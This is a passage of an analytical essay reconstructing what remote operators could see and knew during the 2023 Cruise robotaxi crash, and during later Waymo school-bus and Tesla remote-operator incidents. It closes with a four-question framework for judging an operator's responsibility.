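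Most of this evidence comes from two reports in a single file that Cruise (2024) submitted to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The longer report, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers what Cruise's staff knew and what they told regulators, mostly with clock times to the nearest minute. The other, by the engineering firm Exponent, analyzes the crash and gives times in fractions of a second from the moment the car hit the pedestrian. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two timelines and adds Koopman's own interpretation.

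### The nine seconds after impact

At about 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had stopped partway across a crosswalk, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The times in the table come from Exponent, except for the connection time, which comes from Koopman.

| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
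| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistance connects |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a fault and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

Exponent traced the second movement to the car's collision software. The software worked out which part of the car had been hit from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors detected little of her except a raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact, and made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its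 map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place. It stopped after 20 feet because its wheels were turning at inconsistent rates, which the software treated as a fault. The software never recognized that a person was underneath the car.

The entry for the connection is the only one about the operators and also the vaguest. Koopman cites two pages of the Quinn Emanuel report for it. One gives the operators' reported words, without times, and the other lists answers that Cruise staff prepared for a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The five-second figure therefore probably comes from those prepared answers, not a network log.

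If the figure is right, an operator connected between 0 and 5 s. The car kept moving until 8.8 s, so live video starting at the connection would have included at least the last 3.8 s of movement, even if it reached the screen late.

Whether an operator could have shortened the dragging depends on the same uncertain entry. The car began its final stop on its own at 5.8 s. An operator who connected at 5 s would have had 0.8 s to see the movement, realize that it was wrong and get a command to the car, almost certainly too little time. An operator who connected at 1 s would have had nearly four seconds from when the car moved off, minus the video delay. That might have been enough if Cruise gave its operators a way to stop a moving car.

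### Who decided to pull over

One passage in the Quinn Emanuel report could lead a reader to blame an operator for the car's second movement. As Cruise staff prepared for a meeting with NHTSA on the morning after the crash, Matt Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, suggested an explanation for the movement. According to the report's summary, he suggested that remote assistance had characterized the crash as a "minor collision", for which pulling over was the designed response.

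The timing makes it practically impossible that a remote operator told the car to move. The car was stationary for 0.05 s, far too short for anyone to see it stop and then send a command. An operator reacting to the impact itself would have had 1.83 s, but in that time the car would have had to connect and send pictures, the operator to look at them and choose a response, and the command to travel back. Exponent's account attributes the maneuver to the software's own classification of the collision, which leaves no role for an operator's command.

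The notes of the preparatory meeting also don't support the summary. According to the notes reproduced in the report, Wood said that the car moved as a collision response and that the collision was "detected as a minor collision". The notes don't mention remote assistance at that point. The law firm may have had another source, but it seems more likely that someone writing the summary mistook the software's classification for a person's. On October 16, Cruise told the DMV that the car had decided on its own to move forward and that remote assistance gave input only after the final stop.

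Koopman quotes the summary as the basis for a different decision, the severity label that Cruise's incident team gave the crash. At 9:49 p.m., 20 minutes after the impact, the team labeled it "Sev-1", its category for minor collisions, and did not raise it to "Sev-0" until 11:31 p.m. People chose the "Sev-1" label, and operators may have influenced them, so it could be weak evidence of what the operators reported, unlike the software's classification.

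### What reached the control room

Accounts of the crash often refer to "the video", but at least four sources of images matter for the operators' knowledge.

| Source | What it covers | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-second clip, low resolution, with sound | The collision or the seconds just after it | Remote operators, within seconds |
| Live connection, with sound | The scene from some point in the first 5 s | The operators who connected |
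| 14-second clip, silent | Both collisions, but not the dragging | Remote operators from 9:32 p.m., then Cruise's incident staff and the police |
| 45-second video, nine camera views, silent | The whole event, including the dragging | Cruise staff from 2:14 a.m., though nobody was told until 6:28 a.m. |

The 3-second clip is the hardest to interpret. Quinn Emanuel lists it as covering the three seconds immediately after the collision, while Koopman describes it as showing only the collision. If it ran from 0 to 3 s, it included the stop and the first 1.2 s of the dragging, but if it ended before 1.83 s, it included none of the dragging. Anyone with the file could determine which period it covers by matching its frames to the car's log.

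The 14-second clip shaped what most people at Cruise believed that night. For *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*, Mathews (2024) interviewed an agent who had been on duty in the control room. The agent said that colleagues shared the clip on Slack or showed it to each other directly, and that nobody formally announced the crash to the room. The agent found the clip so hard to watch that they went for a walk. People who learned about the crash this way thought it ended when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

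Cruise could not begin retrieving the 45-second video, an onboard recording, until the police let the company take the car back to its premises. The video shows the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from a side camera throughout the dragging. No operator saw this video during the session, and an operator's screen may not have included that side view.

More than two hours before Cruise staff learned that the full video was ready, Wood used the remote assistance data to work out what had happened. At 3:45 a.m., he wrote in the company's crisis channel that in the first remote assistance session the car had stopped nearly beside the other vehicle and then driven forward one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car as it moved. Wood replied, "I believe so", and added that you could see the picture moving vertically. His estimate was close to the actual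 distance of 20 feet, which is about one and a half lengths of that car.

According to Quinn Emanuel, Wood used a computerized recording that the car generates within seconds of a collision and that a member of the remote assistance team views. His message is therefore good evidence that the control room had been sent data showing the movement, and some evidence that an operator had been shown that data. It is much weaker evidence that an operator understood what was happening, because Wood was an engineer looking for an explanation six hours later, could study the recording for as long as he liked, and still expressed some uncertainty by writing "I believe so".

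Cruise's staff also disagreed about whether the car moved during a remote assistance session. Wood placed the movement in the first session. At 6:25 a.m., the chief operating officer, Gil West, told other senior leaders that the car had moved "before RA [remote assistance] connection". On October 16, the DMV asked whether remote assistance had been connected while the car moved forward, and Cruise said yes.

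These accounts could all be partly true. The car may have started to move before an operator connected and kept moving afterwards, and the session's recording may have included a few seconds from before the connection. But if West was right that all the movement came before the connection, no operator could have watched it live. The network log for those nine seconds and the time the first live frame appeared would probably show whether an operator could have.

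### What the operators reportedly said

On October 10 and 12, a Cruise employee interviewed members of the remote assistance team for an internal review. Quinn Emanuel quotes the employee's notes on two of these operators. One saw "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps." The other saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

The first operator was describing the collision, which happened before the live connection began. They had probably watched the 3-second clip, since the 14-second clip had no sound. The bumps may have been the impact and the wheel running over the pedestrian 0.23 s later, both before the car stopped. If the operator heard them over the live connection, they more likely came from the dragging. The notes do not record whether the operator heard the bumps in the clip or over the live connection, and a follow-up question might have settled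 it.

The detail about the hood may also be wrong. In Exponent's reconstruction, the pedestrian was on the Nissan's hood, then its roof, and landed face down on the road before the Cruise car's front bumper touched her. Koopman takes the operator's words to mean that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's hood. The operator, or the interviewer writing the notes, may have mixed up the two vehicles. By October 10, the operator could also have seen the 14-second clip and read the October 6 *Forbes* article that made the dragging public.

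The second operator's remark that the car was "already" pulling over shows only that the operator noticed it moving and probably joined while it was under way. The car was designed to pull over after a crash, so an operator who did not know that anyone was underneath it might have thought that the system was working properly.

To know about the dragging, an operator had to know both that a person was under the car and that the car was moving. One operator described the person and the other described the movement. There is no published evidence that they spoke to each other during those nine seconds.

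Quinn Emanuel uses stronger wording in its recommendations, where it writes that, according to the notes, two contractors said the car moved after the initial impact and one could "see and hear bumps" as it did. In the earlier quotation, the bumps come after the pedestrian is flung onto the hood, and nothing connects them with the second movement. A reader who saw only the recommendations would think that an operator had described hearing the dragging.

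Other people's reactions to the 45-second video give a rough idea of how easy the dragging was to notice. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, watched it on October 3 with an adviser to San Francisco's mayor. She said she noticed the car move again but not that it was dragging the pedestrian. Another employee, who first watched the video at a meeting with city agencies that afternoon, said the renewed movement "jumped out". This employee immediately thought of the person underneath but did not recall seeing the dragging. A city official at the same meeting asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it.

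None of these viewers was a remote operator. Raman also had a reason to say she had missed the dragging, because her team had not told regulators about it. Still, the employees watched a longer and clearer video than the operators had and did not have to make a decision, and at least two of them reported noticing the movement without seeing the dragging. An operator's remark that the car was pulling over therefore can't be treated as an admission that the operator knew about the dragging.

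There is better evidence that operators learned a person was trapped. At 9:37 p.m., eight minutes after the impact, an operator began speaking through the car to emergency responders. A partial transcript shows the responders repeatedly telling the operator to disable the car and make sure it did not move. By the end of that conversation the operator probably understood that someone was under the car, although the published report summarizes the transcript rather than quoting it. The operator could still have believed that the car had stopped where it hit her.

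Wood's answers to NHTSA add little. On October 3, an official asked him whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. He said yes to both. The official did not specify a time, so Wood may have meant after the car had stopped. His answer about the sensors was at best incomplete, since Exponent found that the software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but never classified or tracked them after the impact.

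### Whether Koopman and Quinn Emanuel disagree

Koopman writes that the remote assistance team "seemed to know of the dragging essentially immediately". Quinn Emanuel reports that, apart from a contractor's photos and videos from the scene, it knows of no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging on the night of October 2. The two statements may be about different people, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

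Koopman is writing about operators, whom he describes as contractors, but Quinn Emanuel's finding is about employees. The firm's report also calls the operators contractors elsewhere, so if it uses "employee" strictly, the finding does not cover them. Koopman makes this point about a neighboring sentence, where the firm says it identified no other Cruise employee who had looked at the remote assistance data before Wood did. That sentence could be true even if an operator had looked at the data at 9:29 p.m.

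However, the firm does not use the words consistently. It mentions the contractor's photos as an exception to a finding about employees, which would be unnecessary if "employees" excluded contractors. Cruise itself referred to "RA employees" when it told *Fortune* that it had offered the operators time off. To find out whom the finding covers, an investigator would need a list of everyone on duty and their employers.

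The two sources also apply different standards of proof. "Seemed to know" is a judgment about what is likely. Quinn Emanuel could believe that an operator probably knew and still report "no conclusive evidence" without contradiction, because that phrase allows for evidence that falls short of proof. Elsewhere in the report, it decides some disputed facts by the weight of the evidence, which is a lower standard than conclusive evidence.

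The operators' words do not fully support Koopman's reading. They show that one member of the team noticed a serious collision with a pedestrian and another noticed the car moving. Together with the data that Wood used, this makes it plausible that somebody in the control room realized what was happening, but it does not show that anyone did, let alone the whole team. Koopman has a stronger case when he criticizes Cruise for having no effective way to pass information from the control room to the crisis team, because the company could have learned a lot by combining what the operators had noticed.

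Quinn Emanuel's finding is also weaker than it sounds, even for employees. Two people told the firm they remembered a discussion of the dragging in the online "war room", and one of them placed it before 4:00 a.m. Two others remembered some discussion that evening or early the next morning about the car having moved. The firm said the second pair's information was unverified and appeared contrary to the weight of the evidence. The firm may be right, but the pair's recollections are still evidence, and an account of who knew what should include them.

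### What the investigators could no longer find out

Cruise interviewed the operators for its own review eight to ten days after the crash, although Quinn Emanuel describes the delay as "weeks". By then, colleagues, video clips and news reports could have influenced any memory of a nine-second event. The only public record of the interviews is fragments of the interviewer's notes, without the questions, so readers cannot tell whether "already pulling over" was an operator's first description or a reply to "Did you see the car pull over?"

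Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on October 25. The firm learned of these two operators only after Cruise announced on December 14 that it was cutting 24% of its workforce. One then declined an interview and the other did not respond. The firm had unlimited access to employees and documents. It interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents, but apparently did not start by identifying everyone who had been connected to the car. If it had requested the session log in the first week, it would probably have gotten the names while the operators were easier to reach.

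The agent who spoke to Mathews said nobody at Cruise had ever contacted them about the crash. The company laid this agent off in November, possibly before the law firm was looking for operators. Another former employee told Mathews, "There's a lot of stuff lost now that people will never know." The laid-off agent does not appear to have handled the session, but could have described who was sitting near the operators and what they said aloud.

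Evidence from the street had similar gaps. A contractor who reached the scene that night took more than 100 photos and videos, including some that showed a trail of blood marking how far the car had traveled after the impact. Cruise told the contractor to bring the phone in and not to post the images on Slack. The contractor believed this was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. Staff uploaded the images to the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m. Quinn Emanuel could not interview four other contractors who had been at the scene.

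More than 100 employees opened that database from 5:11 a.m. onward. The logs record who opened it, but the firm was told that they cannot show who looked at which photos. A log entry therefore does not establish that the trail of blood appeared on an employee's screen. Similarly, the 77 people in the Slack channel when Wood posted his message did not necessarily see it, since some members may have been asleep.

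Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer to establish which video he had played for the DMV on October 3. They confirmed that he had the 45-second video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but could not confirm that he had played the video to the end. Several Cruise employees said that the officials saw all of it at least once, the officials said that they had not, and one employee agreed with the officials. The investigators could not determine what had been on the screen, even though they had more evidence about this meeting than about the operators' nine seconds.

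### How independent the inquiry was

Cruise and its majority owner, GM, were joint clients of the law firm Quinn Emanuel and asked it to examine what Cruise had told government officials. The firm did not interview any of those officials. Its report does not cover the safety of the cars or of Cruise's operations, so it discusses the remote operators mainly where they bear on what managers knew. The firm said the interviews it had missed were not essential to the report's accuracy. That is defensible for a report about meetings with regulators, but not for a reconstruction of what the operators knew. In its recommendations, the firm calls remote operators "a valuable resource" whom Cruise should contact after a crash.

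In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, criticizes the Quinn report's treatment of GM. He points out that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes none of GM's. It mentions that Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in writing only after GM urged it to, but doesn't name anyone at GM or quote what they said. Smith also objects to the heavy redactions in Exponent's report, which hide even the number of cameras on the car, and describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants.

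The redactions also make it harder to establish what the operators could have seen, because the images Cruise could have sent to Arizona depend on how many cameras the car had and where they pointed. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not guarantee that the data were accurate or complete. Time limits also kept it from evaluating every relevant part of the software.

Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. Quinn Emanuel did criticize Cruise in its report, blaming poor leadership, publishing embarrassing messages and saying that the company brought its suspension on itself. But its harshest findings are about executives who had already left or were leaving. A finding that the control room knew about the dragging at 9:29 p.m. would have hurt Cruise more, because the company's defense was that staff who briefed the press that night did not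 yet know. There is no sign that the firm suppressed such evidence, but it had little reason to pursue the question beyond one refusal and one unanswered request.

Exponent's timings are more reliable because they come from the car's recorded data. The gap of 0.05 s reflects poorly on Cruise because it shows that the company's software moved the car, dragging a pedestrian, without waiting for human input.

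### The penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

The authorities punished Cruise for what it failed to tell them, not for anything the operators did. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, on October 3, left out the second movement and the dragging, although staff had discussed both that morning at a meeting attended by more than 100 employees. A paralegal repeated this account in the ten-day report after asking colleagues for updates and finding none. Cruise added the second movement in its third report, in early November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

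The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the safety of the cars and the company's failure to disclose the second movement. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. In January 2024 it offered to pay $75,000 to settle the CPUC's claim that it had withheld information and misled the public. By May, Mathews reports, the proposed fine was $112,500, and the commission approved that amount in June.

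In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports and to accept closer reporting requirements. In November, it admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Ten months earlier, the law firm Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm had said that its findings could change, and Cruise's later admission is a good reason not to treat that conclusion as settled.

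The three fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise also reached a private settlement with the pedestrian, which *Fortune* put at between $8 million and $12 million. GM, which had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise, announced on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the work into driver assistance for its own cars.

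## What public records show about Waymo and Tesla incidents in 2025 and 2026

The public record of the Waymo and Tesla incidents of 2025 and 2026 consists of two short NTSB preliminary reports, a recall filing, and crash narratives that Tesla wrote itself. These documents show that remote operators took part in at least five incidents, but they contain very little about what any of those operators saw. The Cruise investigators published internal messages and sub-second timings for the San Francisco crash, but nobody has done so for these incidents.

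### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. An empty Waymo car was approaching in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes. The NTSB used video to work out what happened next. The bus had several external cameras, including some that photograph vehicles passing its extended stop arms.

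The agency has published only one clock time for the whole incident, "about 7:55 a.m.," so the public record gives the order of the steps but not the time of each one.

| Step | What is known about its place in the order |
|---|---|
| The bus strobes its red lights and extends two stop arms | Probably before the Waymo car stops |
| The Waymo car stops, the first vehicle to do so | Before all the steps below |
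| Three passenger cars pass the bus in the left westbound lane | After the Waymo car stops |
| The Waymo car asks, "is this a school bus with active signals?" | After it stops; before or after the three cars |
| Another passenger car passes in the right eastbound lane | Before the reply; probably after the question |
| A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, replies "No" | After that car has passed |
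| The Waymo car moves off and passes the bus, whose stop arms are still out | After the reply |
| The passenger car behind it does the same | After the Waymo car moves off |

The NTSB wrote that the three cars passed after the Waymo car had stopped, and that the Waymo car sent its question "once stopped". This doesn't establish whether the cars passed before or after the question was sent, so the agent may have seen four cars drive past the bus or only the last of them. The report also omits how long the agent took to answer.

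The answer was wrong, since the stop arms were out when the car left, but the NTSB has not named a cause. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), published two days after the preliminary report, gives human error as the cause in its headline, although the article itself notes that the agency has yet to determine the probable cause. The article also states as fact that the question came after several cars had passed, though that order has not been established. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) covered the same report without naming a cause.

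The headline may turn out to be partly right. The reply caused the violation only if the software acted on it, which the published order fits but does not prove. Even then, the NTSB would probably ask why the car needed to check and why one word from Michigan was enough to send it past the bus. (Who is answerable for a wrong reply is a separate question.)

Waymo has not publicly explained the "No". It told the television station KXAN that it appreciated the NTSB's work and would remain a "committed and collaborative party" to the investigation. Readers can infer little from its silence, because NTSB rules bar parties to an investigation from releasing information about it without the agency's approval. In 2018 the agency removed Tesla from a crash investigation for doing this, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

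In early September 2026, the NTSB was still determining the probable cause, according to its page. It appears not to have released a public docket, the file of interviews, factual reports and exhibits that it normally publishes before or with its conclusions. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027.

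### Why the agent may have answered "No"

The explanations below are possibilities inferred from the published facts, not findings, and two or three could be true together. The middle column shows at which of the four levels of knowledge the information that the signals were on would have been lost.

| Possible explanation | Where the fact was lost | Record that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
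| The signals were not visible in the transmitted video | Before *sent* | The transmitted video, viewed at the size of the agent's pane |
| The image was old or frozen | Between *sent* and *shown* | Network log with the capture time of each frame; any still image attached to the question |
| The agent had the wrong view open | Between *sent* and *shown* | Screen recording, or a log of camera choices |
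| The agent inferred from the passing cars that the signals were off | Between *shown* and *noticed* | Time the session began, to show which cars the agent could have seen; an early interview |
| The agent misread the question | Between *noticed* and *understood* | The question and answer choices as displayed; the agent's replies to the same question in other sessions |
| The question pointed at another vehicle | Before *shown*, or not at all | Overlay data showing which object the software had marked |
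| The agent clicked the wrong answer | Not lost | Click log with cursor positions and button layout; any attempt to correct the answer |

The NTSB described clear weather and daylight, but at 7:55 the sun was only a few degrees above the southeastern horizon, having risen in Austin shortly before 7:30 that morning. The Waymo car was facing east, so the low sun could have caused glare in its forward cameras and left the front of the bus in shadow. The onboard recording would show whether it did, and the transmitted video would show how much compression worsened the view.

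Flashing lights are also hard to judge from a few frames, because a camera may catch a strobe light between flashes. A low frame rate makes it more likely that several frames in a row will show the light dark. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the Austin school district met in December, before this incident, to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". That work may have concerned only what the software could recognize. A strobe caught between flashes would also not explain how the agent missed two stop arms.

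The first three passing cars could have briefly hidden the arms, because they used the lane on the driver's side of the bus, where the arms are. The fourth car was on the Waymo car's right, so it could not have come between the Waymo car and the bus. If the agent answered from a current image, the four cars probably weren't blocking the view of the arms.

Ordinary video delay is an unlikely explanation. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its question, so the signals were probably on before the session began. A frozen stream, or a still image captured before the red lights came on, would better explain what happened.

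At least one car passed the bus before the agent replied, which gives some support to the idea that the agent copied the other drivers. An agent who saw traffic flowing around a bus might reasonably have doubted that its signals were on. That inference would be a poor one in Austin, where Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by CBS News, put past violations by human drivers at more than 10,000 a year, but an agent in Michigan may not have known that. The start time of the session would help a great deal in judging this explanation, because an agent who joined after the first three cars had gone would have seen much less traffic.

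The question left room for error. It covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could deny either. An agent could also take "active signals" to mean turn signals. A worse possibility is that the agent expected the more common question of whether the car may proceed, and clicked "No" to keep it where it was. In that case the agent would have noticed the bus and understood the danger, but sent the car past it by mistake. If other agents also gave odd answers to the same question, that would suggest that the wording was at fault.

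Whether "No" was a truthful answer also depends on what "this" referred to in the prompt. If the software had drawn a box around one of the passing cars, "No" would have been truthful. The NTSB quotes the prompt but does not describe any image or marking that came with it.

Interviewing the agent could help investigators assess most of these explanations, if they did so before the agent's memory faded. The agent had probably handled thousands of other requests by the time the preliminary report appeared on March 3. The record of whether the software marked an object, however, does not degrade with time.

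### Other school bus incidents, and the recall query

The January 12 incident was one of many. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the Austin district had counted 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta schools had counted nine. The published accounts mention a remote operator only in the January 12 case. The NTSB names a second incident, on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but does not say whether the car requested remote assistance.

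Bus camera footage cannot show whether a car passed a stopped school bus because of a remote operator's wrong answer or a software fault, since the two may look exactly alike. Waymo described such a fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is supposed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and installed a fix across the fleet by November 17.

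Waymo does not mention remote assistance in this account, and as the company describes it, the software made the whole mistake. A person watching from the curb would have seen the car stop, wait and go, as the car did in Austin on January 12. NHTSA described a similar maneuver in Atlanta, where a car stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, past students who were getting off. To tell the two kinds of incident apart, an investigator needs to know whether a remote assistance session took place and what the operator answered.

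The fix would probably not have prevented the January 12 incident. It stops the software from prioritizing clearing the road over staying stopped for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. If the operator's "No" led the software to treat the signals as off, the new rule would not have applied. Waymo also says the November release contained "other enhancements" to behavior around stopped buses, without listing them. An investigator should find out whether asking an operator about the signals was one of them, since that would mean the update had moved part of the decision from the software to a person.

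On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that came after it. The most detailed account is an unsigned blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), whose writer claims to have read the agency's filing in full. According to the post, most of the incidents NHTSA identified in an earlier evaluation happened after November 17, 2025, but the agency marks the total as confidential. The query has replaced that evaluation and is not a finding that the fix failed.

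Neither *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* (Chen, 2026) nor the Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions remote assistance as a subject of the query. The query's second aim is broad enough to include it, because a wrong reply from a remote operator could be one cause of the later incidents. NHTSA had also asked Waymo about remote assistance in its December 2025 information request, so it may already have useful answers that aren't public. But the query starts from a software remedy. If NHTSA judges that remedy by counting violations, it could blame the new software for an operator's mistake, or overlook a fault in how the software requests help.

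The hidden total matters for the same reason. In January, CBS News reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since the November update. Most of the Austin cases known at that time seem to have come before the update, while most of NHTSA's came after it. The agency has probably counted many incidents from later months, or incidents that only Waymo knew about. It is unknown how many of them involved an operator.

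Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of progress, though schools were closed for part of that time and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. It doesn't show how often operators give wrong answers, because a car can receive a wrong answer and still wait for the school bus.

### The collision in Santa Monica

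Eleven days after the Austin incident, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB investigators found that she had gotten out of a car waiting in a line of traffic and crossed quickly in front of it. She fell, walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said that its software braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The statement describes what the sensors detected and doesn't show what an operator saw.

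The NTSB has not published the time of the remote agent's 911 call or of the agent's later directions to move the car to the curb, so the call shows only that the agent knew of an emergency at some point after the impact. The NTSB also has not said how the agent learned of the collision. The car was empty, so no passenger could have reported it, but the agent could have learned of it from an automatic alert, live video, a colleague or someone in the street.

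In light of the Cruise crash, the more important question about the directions is whether the agent knew where the child was before telling the car to move. She had probably reached the sidewalk by then, but the images on the agent's screen would show whether the agent could have checked her location. Blad reports that NHTSA's investigation of the collision will cover Waymo's response after the impact, so it may produce the missing times.

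### Tesla's three remote-operator crashes

Waymo's agents sent answers and directions, but three of Tesla's crash reports describe collisions that happened while a remote operator was moving the car or helping to move it. The details in the table come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

| Crash | Speed | Stated sequence | Type of driver in the report |
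|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | 8 mph | The ADS would not go forward, so a safety monitor asked for support; the operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a curb into a metal fence | Blank or in-vehicle |
| Austin, January 2026 | 9 mph | A safety monitor asked for help with navigation; the operator took over and hit a temporary construction barricade | Blank or in-vehicle |
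| Houston, May 2026 | 2 mph | The car had stopped on a dead-end street; it entered a grassy slope during remote support and hit a tree stump | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" |

A safety monitor is a Tesla employee who rides in the car and watches the automated driving system. Engadget reports that neither Austin car had passengers. The Houston crash caused only minor damage.

The Houston report is the first of Tesla's 22 ADS crash reports to use the remote code. Electrek does not specify whether the two Austin reports leave the field blank or list someone in the car. Either way, a researcher who searched the data for remote operators would have found only one of the three crashes. The other two could be identified only when Tesla stopped redacting its narratives.

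The code is weaker evidence about Houston than it seems, because neither the form nor Tesla's narrative clearly separates remote driving from remote advice. Tesla wrote that the car reached the slope "while the ADS was being supported remotely", which suggests that the software was still driving and receiving advice. In the next sentence, however, the "remote assistance operator" continues to recover the vehicle and "they made contact" with the stump, as if the operator was driving. Electrek interprets the whole episode as remote driving. That is plausible for the moment of impact, but the ADS may have driven onto the grass by itself. Determining who was driving at each point would require a second-by-second log of who had control.

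Coded fields can also be wrong. In another Tesla report from the same batch, the narrative describes the car coming to a stop, but the field for its movement before the crash contains "Backing".

Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because the reports cover only crashes. Without the total number of interventions, we can't tell whether three crashes is a high rate.

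For a reconstruction, the narratives leave out nearly everything about the operator's side:

- which cameras the operator could see, and whether the fence, the barricade or the stump appeared in any of them
- how old the picture was, and whether the connection lost frames or froze before contact
- what the operator did with the steering, accelerator and brake, and at what times
- when control passed to the operator, and whether the ADS could still brake
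- in the two Austin crashes, what the safety monitor and the operator said to each other, and whether the monitor tried to stop the car

Delay could have mattered more in Austin than in Houston. On Provost and colleagues' research car, half a second passed between something appearing in front of the camera and the operator's response taking effect, not counting the operator's own reaction time. With the same delay, a car would have traveled 2 meters at 9 mph and about 45 centimeters at 2 mph. But the fence was stationary, so if it was on the screen before the car set off, the operator had plenty of time to see it, and delay would mainly have made the car harder to steer.

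Tesla calls the stump "hidden" but doesn't say from whom. Long grass might have concealed it even from a person standing beside the car. It might also have been below the cameras' view, or visible in a pane that the operator wasn't watching. In the first two cases the vehicle never *sent* any information about the stump, and in the third the workstation may have *shown* it. A photograph of the slope taken the same day would rule out some of these possibilities, but a new one would be less useful because the grass has presumably been mown since.

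The operator's commands would probably reveal the most about what they knew, because a remote driver steers and brakes continuously instead of sending a one-word reply. If the operator braked half a second before the fence, that would suggest they had seen it too late, and if they accelerated steadily until contact, they may not have noticed it or may have pressed the wrong pedal. In its narrative of the July 2025 crash, Tesla says that the operator accelerated and turned left, but not whether they ever braked.

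## From the timeline to responsibility

Suppose the missing log from Tesla's July 2025 crash turned up and showed that the remote operator never braked before hitting the fence. That would settle what the operator did, but not whether the operator was to blame, because the fence might have been outside the cameras' view or the picture might have frozen. An investigator can get from a timeline to a judgment about the operator by asking four questions in order:

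1. Could the operator make the vehicle move, permit it to move, or stop it?
2. Did the screen show the decisive information early enough for the operator to use it?
3. Would a competent operator with the same view, question and time have acted differently?
4. Would acting differently have changed the outcome?

If the answer to any of these questions is clearly no, there is usually no case against the operator, though there may still be one against the people who designed, staffed and ran the system.

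### Asking about the operator

A remote driver controls the vehicle, but a remote assistant's permission matters only if the software needed it, so the log has to show that the car used the reply. Responsibility also depends on whether the operator could stop the vehicle. Regulations that the California DMV adopted in 2026 require that both remote drivers and remote assistants be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. In a crash under these rules, the lack of a stop button would help the operator's case and count against the company. But an operator who has answered, disconnected and moved on to another car can't use a stop button even if the system has one.

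Whether the information appeared in time depends on how long a person needs to use it. If an operator needs one second to notice a stop arm and hold back a click, only the last 0.15 s of the range in the earlier example (0.35 to 1.15 s) is long enough. The records give no reason to treat every value in that range as equally likely, so we can't divide 0.15 s by the range's 0.8 s width and conclude that the operator had about a 19% chance of having enough time.

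The comparison with a competent operator is close to the "reasonable person" test in negligence law. The best way to make this comparison is the replay test with comparable operators. Courts apply the reasonable person test objectively, so an operator whose employer never taught her the school bus rules may fail it even if she was conscientious. Her failure is then also evidence about the employer.

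Investigators need to know what the software would have done with a different answer to judge whether that answer would have changed the outcome. If the Austin agent had answered "Yes", the car would probably have waited, but Waymo cars had also driven past school buses because of a software fault. Engineers can feed the recorded sensor data and the different answer into the same software version to see whether the car would have waited. The company will usually have to run this test, so someone from outside the company should watch.

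### How doubt about one entry spreads

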